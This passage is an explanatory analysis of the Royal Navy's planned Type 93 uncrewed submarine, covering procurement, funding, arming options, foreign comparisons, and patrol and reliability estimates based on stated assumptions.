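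On 12 October the navy invited companies to register their interest and asked for ideas on vessels, payloads, software and maintenance. It said it was initially considering a vessel about 2 metres across and 12 metres long, the same size as Excalibur, but welcomed other sizes. *Britain calls in industry for fleet of drone submarines* (Allison, 2026) quotes the notice at length. The notice is not a commitment to buy anything, so the "fleet" in the headline is an aim rather than an order.

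Responses were due by 29 October. Shephard's *All eyes on Royal Navy's Type 93 market engagement* presents Excalibur and BAE Systems' Herne, another large uncrewed submarine that has been tested at sea, as the main contenders. It suggests that payloads may decide the winner. Anduril is also interested and could offer a third design, which has the advantage that another AUKUS navy has already ordered a version of it.

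The UK Defence Journal reports that the aim is to have the first vessels by 2030. Excalibur took nearly four years from the search for a builder, in early 2022, to its handover in December 2025. At the same pace, starting from October 2026, the navy would receive only one vessel by about August 2030. It could save time by choosing an existing design, but adding weapons and a much longer range would use up some of the time saved.

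### Money for the 2020s, but not yet for the 2030s

The UK government has not published a budget for the Type 93. Its *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) promises more than £5 billion over four years for uncrewed systems across the armed forces, including £1.5 billion for a "Hybrid Navy" of crewed and uncrewed vessels. The plan's foreword assigns the £1.5 billion to the Hybrid Navy, although Naval News attributes all of it to Atlantic Bastion, which is narrower.

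Dods Political Intelligence's *The Defence Investment Plan* says at least £1.3 billion of this is for autonomous maritime capabilities. That has to cover four types of uncrewed vessel, including missile carriers and radar pickets, and early work on a new class of crewed warship. Over four years, £1.3 billion is £325 million a year for five programmes, compared with an average of £1.74 billion a year for the Babcock maintenance contract. A separate £330 million will help protect underwater infrastructure.

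The larger problem is funding after 2030. In the UK Government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*, ministers promised to increase the numbers of all four uncrewed types in the 2030s. But the investment plan leaves spending between 2030 and 2035 unallocated so that the ministry can respond to new threats and technology. That is sensible when designs are changing so quickly, but it means nobody has yet set aside money for a large fleet.

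The plan also bars the ministry from starting work on a new capability until it can show that the work is affordable and deliverable. The first annual progress report, due by July 2027, should help Parliament see whether the Type 93 has passed that test. TWZ's *UK sacrifices its future destroyer as part of massive bet on drones* warns that some of the new uncrewed systems are very high-risk because they are still in development. The navy has given up its planned Type 83 destroyer for this approach, so it would have fewer alternatives if the uncrewed vessels were delayed.

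### Does the Type 93 have to carry weapons?

By early December 2026 the navy had not yet published any detailed requirements, so a strike role was not a formal requirement. The closest official statement is the government's June announcement that the vessels would work with crewed submarines to "seek and destroy enemy submarines". That could mean that the Type 93 fires torpedoes, or that it finds targets for a crewed submarine to attack.

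Other statements suggest plans for weapons but do not confirm them. In February 2026 the minister Luke Pollard said the proposals for Atlantic Bastion contained "options to increase lethality", according to Parallel Parliament's *Navy* (2026). He did not connect them with any particular vessel. Scott writes that the Type 93 "could" carry lethal payloads as well as sensors. In October, after the Mk 48 firing, Shephard still treated any requirement for weapons as an open question.

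The October notice covered AUKUS payloads as well as the vessel, which may let the navy postpone the decision. The navy could order a vessel with a standard bay and later add a weapon from the allies' signature project. The US Department of Defense expects that project's deliveries to start in 2027. But a heavy torpedo affects a vessel's length, balance and safety systems, so designers would need to allow for one from the start.

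If the navy only wants to attack submarines, it may not need a heavyweight torpedo. Britain's lightweight Sting Ray is about 2.6 metres long, and five would weigh less than one Mk 48. Some could fit inside Excalibur if its builders doubled the length of its payload bay. The Sting Ray has a shorter range, so the vessel would have to get closer to its target, and the torpedo's much smaller warhead would pose little threat to large surface ships. But the Sting Ray is already in British service, and Britain would not need American permission to use it.

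### American, Chinese and Russian vessels

Boeing's Orca, the US Navy's largest uncrewed submarine, is about 26 metres long with its payload section, more than twice the length of Excalibur. A diesel generator recharges its batteries when it comes near the surface, which gives it a range of thousands of nautical miles. The US Navy wanted it mainly to lay mines, and ordered five in 2019. In 2022, US government auditors reported that the programme was at least three years late and 64% over its original cost estimate. The navy received the first test vessel in December 2023. Orca's size gives it the range that Excalibur lacks, but its delays and cost overruns show how difficult a larger vessel can be to build.

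China displayed large uncrewed submarines at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Outside analysts estimated from photographs that one, marked AJX002, was 18 to 20 metres long. The parade showed little about range, sensors or reliability, but together with a torpedo test that Chinese researchers apparently carried out in 2010, it suggests that China has worked on armed uncrewed submarines for at least as long as Britain or the United States.

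Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo, roughly 20 metres long, that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. In October 2025 Vladimir Putin said Russia had run one on its reactor at sea. Poseidon destroys itself in an attack, so it is a poor comparison for a vessel that patrols, fires a conventional torpedo and returns.

### The case for arming them

Uncrewed vessels could put torpedoes in more places. A crewed submarine can guard only one area at a time, however many weapons it carries, while ten XLUUVs could wait in ten areas. An enemy would have to treat each of them as a threat, and perhaps unarmed ones too, since it could not easily tell them apart. Even a few armed vessels might therefore slow a Russian submarine or force it to take a longer route.

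Cost is another attraction. Excalibur's design and construction contract was worth £15.4 million, while an Astute costs well over £1 billion, enough for more than 60 Excaliburs at that price. But an Astute can carry 38 torpedoes and missiles, and Excalibur has carried one torpedo. With one weapon each, it would take 38 Excaliburs to match an Astute's load, at about £585 million before torpedoes, crews ashore, maintenance and losses. Armed XLUUVs could still be cheaper, but by much less than a comparison of hull prices implies. Torpedoes would also make up a larger share of the total cost than they do for an Astute, because a new Mk 48 costs several million dollars.

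The strongest reason to remove the crew is that no sailors die if the submarine is lost. An admiral could send an XLUUV into shallow water near an enemy port, or leave it in the path of a stronger force, when it would be wrong to risk a crew of a hundred. But an enemy may also be more willing to attack a vessel with nobody aboard. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, Donald Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard.

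### A 30-day patrol

The time an XLUUV can spend where it is needed depends on its endurance, its speed and the distance from its base. Suppose a vessel patrols an area 1,000 nautical miles away and travels at 5 knots. Each journey takes 200 hours, or 8.3 days. If it can stay at sea for 30 days, the time left on station is:

30 − (2 × 8.3) ≈ 13 days

The vessel would spend more than half of the patrol travelling. The distance, speed and 30-day duration used in this estimate are all assumptions. The distance is roughly that of a voyage from Plymouth towards Iceland, and the speed is plausible for a battery-powered vessel. The duration matches a figure in *RN Project Cabot and Atlantic Bastion*, an unsourced forum post about the navy's planned uncrewed vessels. The navy has not confirmed that figure, and Excalibur's endurance is only about five days, according to published accounts.

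| Distance to station (nautical miles) | Speed (knots) | Endurance (days) | Journey each way (days) | Time on station (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 30 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 30 | 10.4 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 30 | 6.0 | 18.1 |
| 250 | 5 | 30 | 2.1 | 25.8 |
| 250 | 5 | 5 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

The table does not account for the batteries, which limit the benefit of going faster. A vessel uses almost twice as much energy per mile at 7 knots as at 5, because the energy per mile rises roughly with the square of speed. The two journeys in the first example also total 2,000 nautical miles, which would use nearly all of the Dive-XL's published range. It could then do little on station except drift or sit on the seabed, and its sonar and computers would still need power.

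A base closer to the patrol area would make a much bigger difference. Much of the gap between Scotland and Iceland lies within about 250 nautical miles of northern Scotland. From a base there, the same vessel would have nearly 26 days on station. A support ship could serve the same purpose, though it would need protection and might reveal where the submarines were operating.

The distance also affects how many vessels the navy would have to buy. If each one needs ten days in port after a 30-day patrol, keeping one on station 1,000 nautical miles from base takes three vessels. The passage between Iceland and Scotland is a little over 400 nautical miles wide. If a vessel could detect a submarine 10 nautical miles away on either side, a line across the passage would need about 20 vessels on station and 60 in total. With a base 250 nautical miles away, the total would fall to about 31. The detection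 range and the time in port are again assumptions, but any reasonable values would require far more vessels than one or two demonstrators.

### Finding and reaching a target

The assumed 10 miles may be an overestimate for a vessel of Excalibur's size. Submarines listen for one another at low frequencies, which travel farthest, and a sonar needs to be long to find the direction of such sounds. At 100 hertz the wavelength in sea water is about 15 metres, longer than Excalibur. A 150-metre line of microphones could narrow the direction to about 6 degrees. Manta, Excalibur's predecessor, towed an array of this general kind in 2022, but towing adds drag, and the vessel has to keep the cable away from its propeller.

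The sensors of Atlantic Net could find the submarine instead and pass its position to an armed XLUUV. The message would still have to get through to a submerged vessel, and the vessel would then have to reach the target. A vessel that is slower than its target can intercept it only from ahead. If the two speeds are *v* and *V*, it must start within an angle *θ* of the target's course, where:

sin *θ* = *v* / *V*

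For an XLUUV at 5 knots and a submarine at 10, the angle is 30 degrees. If the warning comes when they are 50 nautical miles apart, the XLUUV must start within 25 nautical miles of the submarine's track to intercept it. Against a target at 20 knots, the limit falls to about 12. The torpedo's range extends these distances somewhat, but the target could change course and move out of reach. Armed XLUUVs would therefore work best in narrow passages, with good warning from other sensors.

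The vessel would also have to identify its target reliably. Norwegian, French and American submarines use the same waters as Russian ones, and an acoustic link may be too slow to send the evidence to a person ashore. The legal duties to identify a target are the same for an XLUUV as for a crewed submarine.

### One shot, then a long way home

An XLUUV with one Mk 48 cannot fire again if the torpedo fails or the target escapes. In the patrol example, it would then need 8.3 days to return for another torpedo, time to reload, and 8.3 days to get back. The navy could send vessels in pairs, but that would double the number it had to buy. Carrying several Copperheads or Sting Rays instead would reduce this problem, but their warheads are smaller.

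Reliability matters just as much, because nobody aboard can repair a fault. The navy has published no failure rates for Excalibur, but if, for illustration, a serious breakdown happened once in every 60 days at sea on average, the chance of completing a 30-day patrol without one would be e^(−30/60), or about 61%. About four vessels in ten would fail before they got home. The *Atlantic Bastion plans advancing* notice describes Excalibur as a testbed, and long voyages without weapons may be its most useful tests.

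A vessel that breaks down may sink, drift ashore or float until somebody finds it. In December 2016 a Chinese naval crew took an American survey drone from the South China Sea while its mother ship was nearby, and China returned it a few days later. An armed XLUUV would be more valuable to capture, because its captors would also get a torpedo with modern sonar and guidance. Designers could make the vessel flood itself or erase its data, but a ship like the Yantar might still be able to reach a sunken torpedo. If the vessel returns with its torpedo aboard, a recovery team has to approach a 1.7-tonne weapon, containing fuel and explosive, that nobody has inspected for a month.
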